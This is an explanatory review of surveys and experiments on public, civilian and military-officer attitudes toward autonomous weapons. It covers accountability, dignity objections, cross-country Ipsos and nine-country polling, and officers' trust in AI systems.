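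When the larger survey asked respondents to compare the drones directly, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths with the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. The sentence about officers did not significantly change these comparisons, so the experiment does not establish that Americans are indifferent to accountability, or show how they would choose if they believed the accountability problem had been solved.

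People may also have several objections at once. A respondent who thinks the autonomous drone is both unaccountable and immoral might still reject it even if the accountability problem were solved, although she cares about both.

In another result from the larger survey, respondents who thought accountability would be harder with the autonomous drone were no less likely to choose it than everyone else. This is better evidence that accountability matters little to this choice. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group of the main experiment brought up responsibility unprompted. By contrast, in a 2020 Ipsos poll that the team cites, about 53% of opponents agreed that such weapons would be unaccountable. Many people seem to accept this concern when a pollster raises it, but not to use it when choosing between two drones. They might still consider it when deciding whether to support an inquiry,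 compensation for victims or a new law.

### Who gets the blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a stronger version of the accountability objection in 2007. He argued that when a weapon makes its own decisions, neither its programmer nor its commander may deserve blame for a war crime, and the machine cannot be blamed because it cannot suffer punishment. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned his example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, recruited from paid-work websites.

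In one experiment, participants read a story in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Half of the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and half that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The two groups judged the bombing about equally wrong.

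Participants held General Smith more morally responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent Woods, and the difference was moderate to large in all three countries. They held the AI less responsible than Woods, but Americans and Germans still rated it above the midpoint of a scale from "not responsible at all" to "completely responsible". When Kneer and Christen averaged the scores of commander and pilot, they found no significant difference between the all-human team and the team with the AI. The sentence about accountable officers may have had no measurable effect partly because people already expect somebody to be responsible, even if philosophers think nobody deserves to be.

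Two American studies had conflicting results on whether people blame human operators less when weapons are more autonomous. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), a representative sample blamed a drone's operator less for mistaken civilian deaths as the drone's autonomy increased. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (Rosendorf et al., 2022), the level of autonomy did not change how much respondents blamed commanders and operators, although they found strikes by more autonomous weapons less ethical and approved of them less.

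The results may differ because blame shifts from one person to another. An operator who only supervises has less to do with a mistake, while the commander who chose the weapon may have more. A study that measures blame for both could therefore find no overall change, even if a study of the operator alone finds a drop in blame. Kneer and Christen's result for General Smith fits this explanation, although his pilot committed a deliberate crime, whereas the victims in the American studies died by accident. None of these experiments tests the explanation directly.

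Zwald and colleagues also measured two kinds of trust. As the system became more autonomous, trust in its reliability hardly changed, but interpersonal trust, the kind people usually place in one another, declined. The stable trust in reliability is surprising, since Rosendorf's respondents expected the autonomous drone to make far more mistakes. The question format may explain this, because Rosendorf's respondents estimated both risks side by side, which invites people to look for a difference. The decline in interpersonal trust suggests an objection that greater accuracy would not remove, since a soldier might believe that a machine hits its targets and still not trust it as he trusts a comrade.

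### Dignity and the execution machine

A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked their 999 respondents further questions, and 836 answered. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read about a government that was considering an autonomous machine for executing prisoners, and said whether it would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. The team averaged the three answers into one score for concern about dignity.

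People who scored higher on concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This link was statistically significant, but not after the sample was weighted. It also depended on what people had read, with no significant link in the two groups told that the remote-controlled drone was riskier for civilians.

The score is a rather poor measure of concern for dignity. Someone can believe that terrorists deserve dignified treatment without thinking that a machine threatens their dignity. Agreeing that only humans should kill humans is almost the same as preferring a human-controlled drone, so a correlation between the two would be unsurprising.

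In response to more direct questions in the larger survey, 71% saw no difference between the drones in how far they violated human dignity, but 41% thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a human operator. In the main experiment's written answers, nobody in the control group used the word "dignity", though one person wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands" and others said that computers lack compassion. Horowitz had warned in his 2016 exchange with Carpenter that moral attitudes are often unconscious and therefore hard to put into words. Participants may therefore have had objections that philosophers would describe as concerns about dignity, without using the word themselves.

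The team also tested whether eight beliefs predicted the choice of drone, using about 160 people who had stated their beliefs before choosing. Three beliefs predicted choosing the autonomous drone: that it would misidentify fewer civilians, had a better chance of completing the mission, or killed more ethically than a human operator. The belief about ethics still predicted the choice after the analysis accounted for beliefs about mistakes, so people who thought the drone "less ethical" probably didn't just mean that it was less accurate. With so few people, the analysis could easily have missed the effects of other beliefs.

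### Which objections should last

Whether an objection is moral is a separate question from whether better technology could remove it. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) build a theory on this distinction. They argue that the stability of an attitude depends on moral conviction, the feeling that an issue is a matter of right and wrong, and on whether the person is concerned with the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. Together, these two factors give four kinds of reasoning, which the invented comments below illustrate.

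| | Concerned with outcomes | Concerned with the weapon itself |
|---|---|---|
| **With moral conviction** | "It will kill innocent people, and that's wrong." | "No machine should ever decide to kill." |
| **Without moral conviction** | "It won't hit what we aim it at." | "I don't like handing things over to computers." |

An earlier draft, Horowitz and Maxey's *Morally Opposed?* (2020), derived four types from a slightly different pair of dimensions, effectiveness and morality. Its names for the types are still useful: moral outcome, moral instinct, operational outcome and technology sceptics.

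If the theory is right, many people in the left-hand column should come to accept a well-tested and accurate weapon, including those with strong moral convictions. Testing and accuracy should matter much less to someone who thinks that no machine should ever decide to kill. The reaction of someone who just dislikes computers is harder to predict, but because they have no conviction to defend, they might get used to autonomous weapons as people got used to autopilots.

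Horowitz and Maxey tested their categories in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents objected for different kinds of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. The findings support both Carpenter's view that many people treat the issue as a moral one and Horowitz's earlier argument that many answers depend on context.

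The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues measured only the first row's right-hand cell, which they call principled opposition. Respondings rated three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed more strongly were less supportive of a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. This association was modest, other things being equal (standardised coefficient −0.17). For average support across all six military uses of AI in the survey, the coefficient was close to zero. Principled opponents of killing by machine therefore had no general objection to military AI, such as software that analyses satellite images.

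A belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor of support for the lethal system, at 0.74. But these comparisons call for caution because, oddly, people who thought AI was riskier were also more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that respondents who see AI as dangerous may want their own army to have it. Some respondents may also give high ratings to everything. That habit would make principled opposition look less important than it is, because they would agree that killing by machine is wrong and then rate the lethal system as appropriate.

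### Can a moral objection give way?

The jump from 14% to 62% does not by itself prove that most opposition to autonomous weapons is non-moral. These objections changed with the facts, but moral objections may do so too.

Many moral principles require people to consider the facts before they judge. For example, a respondent might believe that an army must use whichever weapon kills the fewest civilians. In the control group, she assumes that a human pilot makes fewer mistakes and chooses the remote-controlled drone. If she reads that the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes, she applies the same principle and chooses that one. In Horowitz and Maxey's terms, her objection is moral and contingent, and Rosendorf and colleagues are careful to call their respondents' attitudes contingent rather than amoral.

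The forced choice hides a different kind of moral objection, because respondents can pick the autonomous drone without accepting autonomous weapons. Anna, the invented respondent who rejects all killing by machine but still preferred an autonomous drone to deadlier artillery, would probably be among the 62%. So might a pacifist who wanted to answer "neither" but had to pick the less harmful drone.

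The team also ran an analysis that kept "neither" as an answer and placed it halfway between the two drones. This is better than discarding it, but people who reject both drones, such as pacifists, are not half in favour of the autonomous one. Reporting separately how many people in each group chose "neither" would show whether better accuracy changes the minds of people who reject both weapons or only of people who were willing to use one.

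The experiment is still strong evidence against the claim that most Americans would want a human to choose the targets even if more civilians died as a result. In the groups where the human-controlled drone was riskier, only about a third chose it. These people are the most likely to object to AI targeting whatever the consequences, but some of them may just not have believed the figures. Whether someone's answer changes is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they object on principle.

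Rosendorf and colleagues predict that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove more reliable than human-operated ones, but this goes beyond their evidence. They told respondents as fact that the autonomous weapon was more accurate, whereas in real life generals and campaigners would argue about it. Respondents also could not choose to cancel the strike or ban the weapon. The researchers acknowledge that the technology may not improve that much, and they advise campaigners to combine arguments about mistakes with moral arguments, because the arguments about mistakes could lose force.

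A newer design could separate these groups better. Chan and Kurtis's *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered in May 2026, is a plan to survey about 1,500 Americans, half about autonomous weapons and half about AI judges. Respondents first choose between human decision-making and an AI system with the same results. The AI's advantage then grows in steps from 1% to 30%, and up to 100% for those who still refuse. The survey asks about military success, civilian protection and cost separately, and classifies anyone who refuses every improvement in all three as a "never-switcher".

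Respondents in the weapons half can also cancel or double a planned $100 donation to Stop Killer Robots, but doing either would cost them a possible bonus of 75 cents. This lets them oppose the weapons without having to choose one. A respondent who accepts the AI system at a 10% advantage and then gives up the bonus to double the donation would be much like Anna.

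## How answers differ between countries

Carpenter, Horowitz and Rosendorf's team all surveyed Americans. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the polling company Ipsos to run international polls in January 2017, late 2018 and late 2020. Ipsos did not name a sponsor when it released the 2017 results, but *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) lists that poll among those the campaign commissioned.

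Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries…* (2019) reports that in the second poll, 61% of 18,795 adults were opposed, 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure. Opposition was highest in Turkey (78%), South Korea and Hungary (both 74%). Supporters outnumbered opponents only in India, by 50% to 37%, and Israelis split evenly.

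The third poll covered 28 countries and gave almost the same result. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) puts opposition at 61%, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* puts it at 62%. These figures are averages across countries, not weighted by population. Weighting the 2018 results by population would put opposition at only a little over half, mostly because of India.

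Ipsos also gave opponents a list of concerns and let them choose several. In 2018, 66% of them agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 54% that they would be unaccountable and 45% that they might fail technically. Only opponents saw the list, so about 40% of all respondents chose the moral objection. Some of them may not have thought of that objection before they read the list.

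Opponents' reasons varied a lot between countries. Only 17% of Turkish opponents worried about technical failures, compared with 65% of Australian ones. Making the weapons more reliable would presumably reduce opposition more in Australia than in Turkey, but 68% of Australian opponents chose the moral objection, which reliability would not resolve. About three quarters of opponents in Argentina and Mexico said the weapons would be unaccountable, but only 32% in Brazil did. That gap may partly reflect translation, because "unaccountable" has no exact equivalent in many languages.

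A more direct question about a treaty produced a larger majority. In October 2019, the pollster YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their country should work towards an international ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019), 73% said yes and 13% said no.

### Large swings in two years

Opposition changed much more in individual countries than overall. The 2017 national figures below are the 2018 results minus the changes Human Rights Watch reported, so they may be off by a percentage point.

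| Opposed to use in war | January 2017 | Late 2018 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 60% | 53% |
| France | 46% | 59% | 47% |
| Turkey | 57% | 78% | 73% |
| Brazil | 52% | 46% | 62% |
| Russia | 69% | 59% | 58% |
| Germany | 65% | 72% | 68% |
| United States | 45% | 52% | 55% |
| All countries in the poll | 56% | 61% | 62% |

Ipsos gave its 2018 results a margin of five points for a country with 1,000 respondents, after allowing for weighting, so two such polls could differ by about seven points by chance. French opposition changed by more than that, rising 13 points from 2017 to 2018 and then falling 12 by 2020. Human Rights Watch says Ipsos revised the question slightly after 2017, which might explain some of the rise. The 2018 and 2020 questions were identical, so a change in wording does not explain the fall.

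Horowitz suspected that many people have no real opinion about these weapons, and the French results are consistent with that. In 2020, 30% of French respondents were unsure, more than in any other country polled. Ranking countries by just one of these polls would therefore be unwise. The polls are also dated, since Ipsos finished the last one more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

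### Nine countries and six military uses of AI

Ipsos ran Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey online between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 people in each country. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

Three of the uses were not lethal: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The table gives the average ratings for three of the six uses. Its last column shows, also on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

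| | Analysing satellite images | Suggesting attacks | Autonomous defence system | "Machines should never decide" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
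| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous defence system got the lowest rating of the six uses in every country. People objected more when the system could kill. They do not seem to dislike automation itself, because they rated the AI-controlled jamming drones about as highly as the software that recommends evacuation routes.

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. The average Spanish respondent strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone, yet rated a system that destroys enemy units on its own as fairly appropriate. Some people may have pictured "enemy units" as tanks or missiles, not soldiers. The word "defence" probably raised the ratings too. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they described a defensive system, whereas the debate is mainly about offensive weapons. The ratings are therefore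 weak evidence of what people would think of a drone that searches a town for fighters.

### Where the middle of the scale is

Jungherr and colleagues measure support on a scale from 1 to 7, which has a midpoint of 4. They give the midpoint as 3.5 when they write that average support is above it in every country and for every use, and they conclude that people lean towards qualified acceptance. They use the correct midpoint when they note that the British rating of 3.89 for the autonomous system falls below it.

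Whether the midpoint is 3.5 or 4 makes no difference for most of the survey, because 53 of the 54 national averages are above 4, but it matters for the autonomous system. With a midpoint of 3.5, even the British seem to lean towards accepting the system. If the midpoint is 4, the British, German, Finnish and American averages are all within about a third of a point of it, and the British average is so close that sampling error could explain the difference.

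A score of 4 may not be neutral either. On a scale from "not at all" to "completely" appropriate, one person might choose 4 to mean "moderately appropriate" and another to mean "I can't decide". The averages also don't show how divided people are. German answers about the autonomous system had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so many Germans rated it far below 4 and many others far above.

The averages also exclude people who said they could not assess these uses. In France, 28.5% gave that answer for all six, compared with 6.6% in China. People who objected to killing by machine on principle were more likely to give no rating, so the averages probably make the public look somewhat more favourable than it is, especially in France.

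### Comparing averages across countries

British and Taiwanese people with the same attitude might choose different numbers, so the British score of 3.89 and the Taiwanese score of 5.06 may not be directly comparable. "Completely appropriate" may sound stronger in one language than in another, or people in one country may avoid low scores out of politeness. When a set of questions works the same way in different groups, researchers say it has measurement invariance, and they test for this in stages.

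Configural invariance, the weakest form of measurement invariance, requires answers to the same groups of questions to be correlated in every country. For example, people in each country who rate one lethal use highly should also tend to rate the other lethal uses highly. Metric invariance also requires a given difference in attitude to lead to the same difference in answers in every country. Scalar invariance further requires people with the same attitude to give the same answers, whichever country they live in.

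A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high illustrates the difference between metric and scalar invariance. It correctly measures how much the temperature has risen since the morning, which requires only the equivalent of metric invariance. But comparing its reading with one from an accurate thermometer in another city could give the wrong answer about which city is warmer, because that comparison requires scalar invariance.

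Jungherr and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers from all nine countries. They then required more and more of the model to be identical across countries and checked how much worse it fitted, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit. By convention, a drop of more than 0.010 from one stage to the next counts as a failure. When they treated all six uses as one scale, the index fell by 0.002 at the metric stage and 0.015 at the scalar stage, so the model failed at the scalar stage. When they separated lethal from non-lethal uses, the index fell by 0.009 at the scalar stage, so the model narrowly passed.

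They can therefore compare what predicts support in different countries, such as whether people who are optimistic about AI are more supportive in both Germany and Taiwan. Comparing national averages for the three lethal uses together is just about defensible, but comparing averages for all six uses is not. The test does not validate any single question, so the differences between countries in the table are only approximate. The same caution applies to the Ipsos polls, because this kind of test needs several related questions and Ipsos asked only one about support.

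Comparisons within a country are safer than comparisons between countries. The British respondents all answered in the same language and on the same scale, so the fall from 5.08 for satellite analysis to 3.89 for the autonomous system very likely reflects a real difference in what they accept.

### People differ more than countries do

Only about 5% of the variation in support for the six uses is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. A typical national average is about 0.3 points from the overall average, whereas a typical person is about 1.25 points from their own country's average. The share of variation between countries is roughly the same for the autonomous system alone.

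National differences can still be important. The same calculation for the 2018 Ipsos poll gives about 4%, even though opposition ranged from 37% in India to 78% in Turkey. Every country has many people on both sides, so knowing which country someone lives in does not help much in guessing their opinion, though it would help a lot in guessing the result of a referendum there.

Differences within a country can be just as large as differences between countries. In the United States in 2017, 45% of men but only 23% of women supported using autonomous weapons, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. In the 2020 poll, 54% of people under 35 were opposed, compared with 69% of those aged 50 to 74.

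In the nine-country survey, the belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for both military AI in general and the autonomous system. Other things being equal, each extra point of this belief went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, and each extra point of hawkishness (willingness to use military force) went with 0.17 points more. When the researchers accounted for these and their other predictors, the variation between countries fell by about half. Countries therefore seem to differ partly because some have more hawks and AI optimists than others.

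Some of this may come from respondents who seem to give high ratings to everything. That habit could also explain why support for military AI was higher among people with more confidence in international rules, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite.

Trust in particular countries had a smaller effect. People who trusted Russia less were slightly more supportive of military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but there was no clear link elsewhere. Americans and Britons who trusted the United States more were also slightly more supportive.

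### Experiments outside the United States

People in different countries may react to new information in the same way, even if their initial levels of support differ. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. As in their original American experiment, they varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets. They also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Earlier experiments had often used terrorists, and people may approve of almost any weapon against them.

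Peace Research Center Prague reports that the information about risk had similar effects in all four countries and that the type of enemy made no significant difference. Accuracy therefore matters not only to Americans, and its importance does not seem to depend on the enemy being a group like Boko Haram.

Respondents in China were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries, but a factor such as better accuracy could still have a similar effect in each country. If, hypothetically, better accuracy raised support from 10% to 50% in Germany and from 25% to 65% in China, the effect would be 40 points in both countries, although support would be higher in China before and after.

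Research on remote-controlled drones has also found similar reactions in different countries. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Like Americans, these Europeans preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, but became less supportive after reading ethical and moral arguments. Reading that drones reduce the risk to soldiers made no significant difference, perhaps because respondents already knew that drones carry no crew. In Horowitz's experiments, by contrast, protecting troops was one factor that made Americans more favourable to autonomous weapons.

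Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked Japanese respondents whether Country A, which is fighting in a city in Country B, should send soldiers or use autonomous weapons. If A sends soldiers, 10 of them will be casualties, along with 100 of B's fighters and 100 of B's civilians. If A uses autonomous weapons, it will have no casualties and B will have 100 in total.

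Respondents in Arai and Matsumoto's study tended to choose autonomous weapons, although the researchers had expected them to avoid them. Civilian casualties influenced the decision more than casualties among fighters did. Men were more willing than women to use the weapons, and there was some evidence that people were more willing when Japan was defending itself.

The experiment's result looks very different from that of the 2018 Ipsos poll, in which only 14% of Japanese respondents supported using autonomous weapons. But 38% were unsure, the highest share of any country, which means many people could still be persuaded. Opponents could also choose the weapons in the experiment without approving of them, because this prevented 110 of 210 casualties.

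In a second scenario, the weapon was remote-controlled instead of autonomous, and Japanese respondents were no more willing to use it. This seems to conflict with the American experiment in which 86% preferred a human pilot when both drones were equally risky. However, the Americans chose between the two drones, while the Japanese compared each weapon with sending soldiers. With so many lives at stake, the Japanese respondents may have paid little attention to who or what picked the targets.

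The Japanese result is also harder to generalize to the whole country because Arai and Matsumoto kept only 445 of 1,200 responses after checking whether people were paying attention and understood what an autonomous weapon was. These respondents probably gave more considered answers than the Japanese public would.

### Did Chinese opinion reverse?

In 2018, 60% of Chinese respondents told Ipsos they opposed autonomous weapons, close to the average for all countries. In 2026, Chinese respondents gave the autonomous defence system an average rating of 4.98, higher than in every other country except Taiwan. The two surveys asked different questions, so these results do not by themselves show that Chinese opinion changed.

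But China was already one of the more supportive countries in 2018, with 32% of respondents in support, the fourth highest of the 26 countries. Only 8% were unsure, compared with 24% in the United States and 25% in Britain, so more of them took a side. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 65% were opposed in China, compared with 68% in the United States, 72% in Britain and 84% in Germany.

The date also matters, because Chinese opposition was higher in 2018 than in the other two polls. In January 2017, 47% supported the weapons and 36% opposed them. By 2020, opposition had fallen to 53%. Such large changes suggest that many people had no firm opinion, or that one of the samples was unusual. Jungherr and colleagues did not repeat Ipsos' question, so their survey cannot show whether opinion has changed since.

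Ipsos had asked about "lethal" weapons in war, whereas Jungherr and colleagues used much gentler wording in 2026, describing a defence system. The gentler wording probably made answers more favourable, but it was used in every country. It can explain why China's two results look so different, but not why Chinese respondents rated the system higher than German respondents did, unless the Chinese respondents care more about whether a weapon is defensive.

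Both surveys used Ipsos' online panel, so the type of sample is not a good explanation for a change. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the country's population. They may like new technology more than other Chinese people do, but that would have affected both surveys.

Chinese respondents agreed less than people in any of the other eight countries that machines must never make life-and-death decisions alone, and they also saw the least risk in AI. Their answers therefore do not seem to come from a general tendency to give higher ratings, which should have raised their agreement with that statement too. However, none of these surveys can rule out that some respondents were reluctant to criticise the military in an authoritarian state.

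A real difference is also plausible, because Chinese respondents scored about one point higher than Germans on belief in the benefits of AI and 1.25 points higher on hawkishness. Multiplying these gaps by the 0.45 and 0.17 from the nine-country survey gives an expected difference of about 0.66 points in support for military AI. The measured difference was 0.56. This is only a rough check, since it assumes that people in both countries use the scales the same way.

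So the Chinese public was probably comparatively favourable all along. *Mind over Metal* ran the same experiment in four countries and also found higher support in China.

### The people nobody asked

The campaign's polls did not cover Ukraine, Libya, Yemen, Iraq, Syria or Iran, where armies have used, or reportedly used, autonomous weapons or AI that recommends targets. South Africa was the only African country included. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes a later poll that left out the same places and dropped Russia. Jungherr and colleagues note that they did not survey Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea or Turkey.

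The campaign's last two polls included Israelis but not Palestinians in Gaza. *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Hoppenbrouwers, 2024) describes how Israel's army has since used an AI system called Lavender to help select targets there. Online polls also miss people without internet access, which is a much bigger problem in India than in Sweden.

The experiments put respondents on the side that fires the weapon. American respondents in Rosendorf's study chose a drone to attack a Nigerian village, and the Japanese respondents decided on behalf of Country A. A researcher could also ask Nigerians which drone they would prefer above their own village. Their answers might surprise campaigners, because the people who live there have the most reason to want the drone that kills fewer civilians. They also have the most reason to doubt an army's claim about which drone that is.

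Ukrainians might have especially mixed views, because Russia uses autonomous weapons against them while their own army relies heavily on drones. Surveys in other countries are a poor guide to their views, because even countries in similar positions can differ widely. Finland and Taiwan both face a direct threat from a powerful neighbour, but of the nine countries, respondents in Taiwan rated the autonomous defence system highest and those in Finland rated it third lowest.

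## How soldiers and officers differ from civilians

Soldiers may have to fight beside autonomous weapons and may be held responsible for what the weapons do, but researchers have surveyed far fewer soldiers than civilians. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) point out in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that writers on the subject generally assume soldiers are more supportive. Testing that assumption requires asking both groups the same question, which few researchers have done.

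### One drone strike, two groups of judges

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gave the same story to 239 people who worked for the Dutch Ministry of Defence and 294 civilians on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In the story, an armed drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq, detects a car approaching the convoy at high speed. The four people inside have what look like large weapons, and the driver is a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road.

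Each respondent read one of three versions, all with the same deaths. A human operated the drone in one version, and the drone was autonomous in the other two. One of the autonomous versions added that the drone "independently deliberates between a series of options" and weighs the pros and cons before it attacks.

Respondents then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The statements covered blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. The table gives the average ratings for three of them, with a range where ratings differed between the two autonomous versions.

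| Statement | Defence staff: human-operated | Defence staff: autonomous | Civilians: human-operated | Civilians: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The actions of the drone respect human dignity" | 36 | 24–28 | 29 | 31 |
| "The actions of the drone worry me" | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| "The drone is to blame for the action" | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

In this study, defence staff cared more than civilians about who made the decision. Both groups worried more about the autonomous drones than the human-operated one and supported them less. The paper's abstract says both groups also thought the autonomous drones showed less respect for human dignity, but the ratings support this only for defence staff. Civilians rated all three versions about the same. Defence staff rated their trust in the human-operated drone at 41 and in the autonomous ones at 30, while civilians' trust ratings stayed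 between 40 and 43.

Civilians blamed the autonomous drone more than the human-operated one, much as Kneer and Christen's respondents held an AI system partly responsible for a war crime. Defence staff blamed the autonomous drone less. In the same research, the ministry's staff attributed more thought, free will and goal-setting to the autonomous drone than to the human-operated one, although Verdiesen (2020), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, had predicted that military personnel would not think of an autonomous weapon as having a mind. This counts against the explanation that they blamed it less because they see any weapon as a tool. Perhaps they took "the drone" to include its operator when it had one, and blamed the operator.

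### Why the Dutch comparison is weak

Neither sample was representative. Verdiesen and colleagues emailed a link to about 40 military personnel, who passed it on to others, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. The "military" sample also included 90 civilian employees of the ministry, more than a third of the total.

Men made up 95% of the defence staff but 57% of the civilians. The defence staff worked in the Netherlands, while Verdiesen and colleagues describe their samples as coming from north-west Europe and the United States. Military service could explain any disagreement between the two groups about dignity, but so could nationality, sex or the kind of person who does paid tasks online.

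Comparisons within each sample are safer, because the researchers assigned the versions at random, but those among the defence staff may still be biased. The basic autonomous version ended up with 32 more respondents than the human-operated one, a large gap when no version had more than 96. Verdiesen suggests that some people expected a survey about autonomous weapons and gave up when they saw an ordinary drone. If so, those who stayed to judge the human-operated drone may have had different opinions from the rest. The software may instead have distributed the versions unevenly, which would not bias the results.

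### How many troops did Carpenter ask?

Carpenter's 2013 survey of Americans avoids some of these problems, because soldiers and civilians were in the same national sample and answered the same question. Among all respondents, 55% opposed using autonomous weapons. According to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'*, the University of Massachusetts press release, opposition was 73% among active-duty troops, 63% among veterans and 62% among people with family in the military. Active-duty troops were also the most likely to be strongly opposed, at 65%.

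The university did not say in its release how many active-duty troops that 73% represents, but it cannot be many. About 1.4 million of roughly 240 million American adults were on active duty in 2013, so a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the population would include about six. The percentages suggest there were more than that. If every answer counted equally, the smallest group that could produce both 73% opposed and 65% strongly opposed is 26 people, with 19 opposed, 17 of them strongly. Pollsters usually weight answers, though, so even this is a guess.

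With 26 people, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 90%. The result for veterans is probably more reliable because about one American adult in eleven was a veteran, which suggests a group of around 90. That still gives a margin of about ten points, so 63% is not clearly different from 55%. The survey is decent evidence that American troops were not much more favourable than civilians, but weak evidence that they were more opposed.

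### What makes officers trust a system

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has studied more senior people. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment on officers at that college and the Naval War College, where the American military sends many of its future generals and admirals. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) gives the full results.

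The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI system against an equally powerful enemy. Nine attributes of the system varied at random:

- whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or collecting intelligence
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- how many civilian casualties it caused
- how many American soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
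- who regulated it
- which other country had it

The officers saw nine systems, one at a time, and rated each from "strongly distrust" to "strongly trust", whereas in the usual conjoint experiment people choose between two. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the average rating changed when one attribute changed.

| Change in the system | Change in trust |
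|---|---|
| Civilian casualties: from 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Control: from shared with a person to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.09 |
| Purpose: from strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.05 |

These numbers are changes in a trust rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. Full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a point on the original five-point scale, which does not mean that 9% of officers stopped trusting the system. The highest number of civilian casualties lowered it by about one and a quarter points, over three times as much. Like Rosendorf's civilian respondents, the officers cared about human control, but less than they cared about casualties.

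They trusted systems that shared control with a person more than manually operated ones, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, above the middle of the scale, but that average includes systems that only collect intelligence or relay messages. Trust fell further when full autonomy was combined with strikes. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from any strike system without a human to hold accountable.

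Some officers also described how they weighed lives against each other. One would accept civilian casualties if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers". Others may have weighed them differently, but civilian casualties affected officers' trust ratings more than American lives saved did, which is some evidence that officers don't think only of their own side.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports a small sample of nearly 100 usable responses, which it calls a convenience sample. Each officer rated nine systems, producing more than 800 ratings. The additional ratings help in comparing the systems' attributes, but they do not make the sample more representative of the American military.

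It is also doubtful that the results apply to strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, although Lushenko's 2026 article claims they do. The officers read about a technology that the army uses in a war, not about advice to a president or a general. In 2024 Lushenko described the same experiment as being about the battlefield. He argues that senior officers weigh similar considerations at every level of war. That is plausible, but another of his experiments gives some reason to doubt it.

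### Approving a system without trusting it

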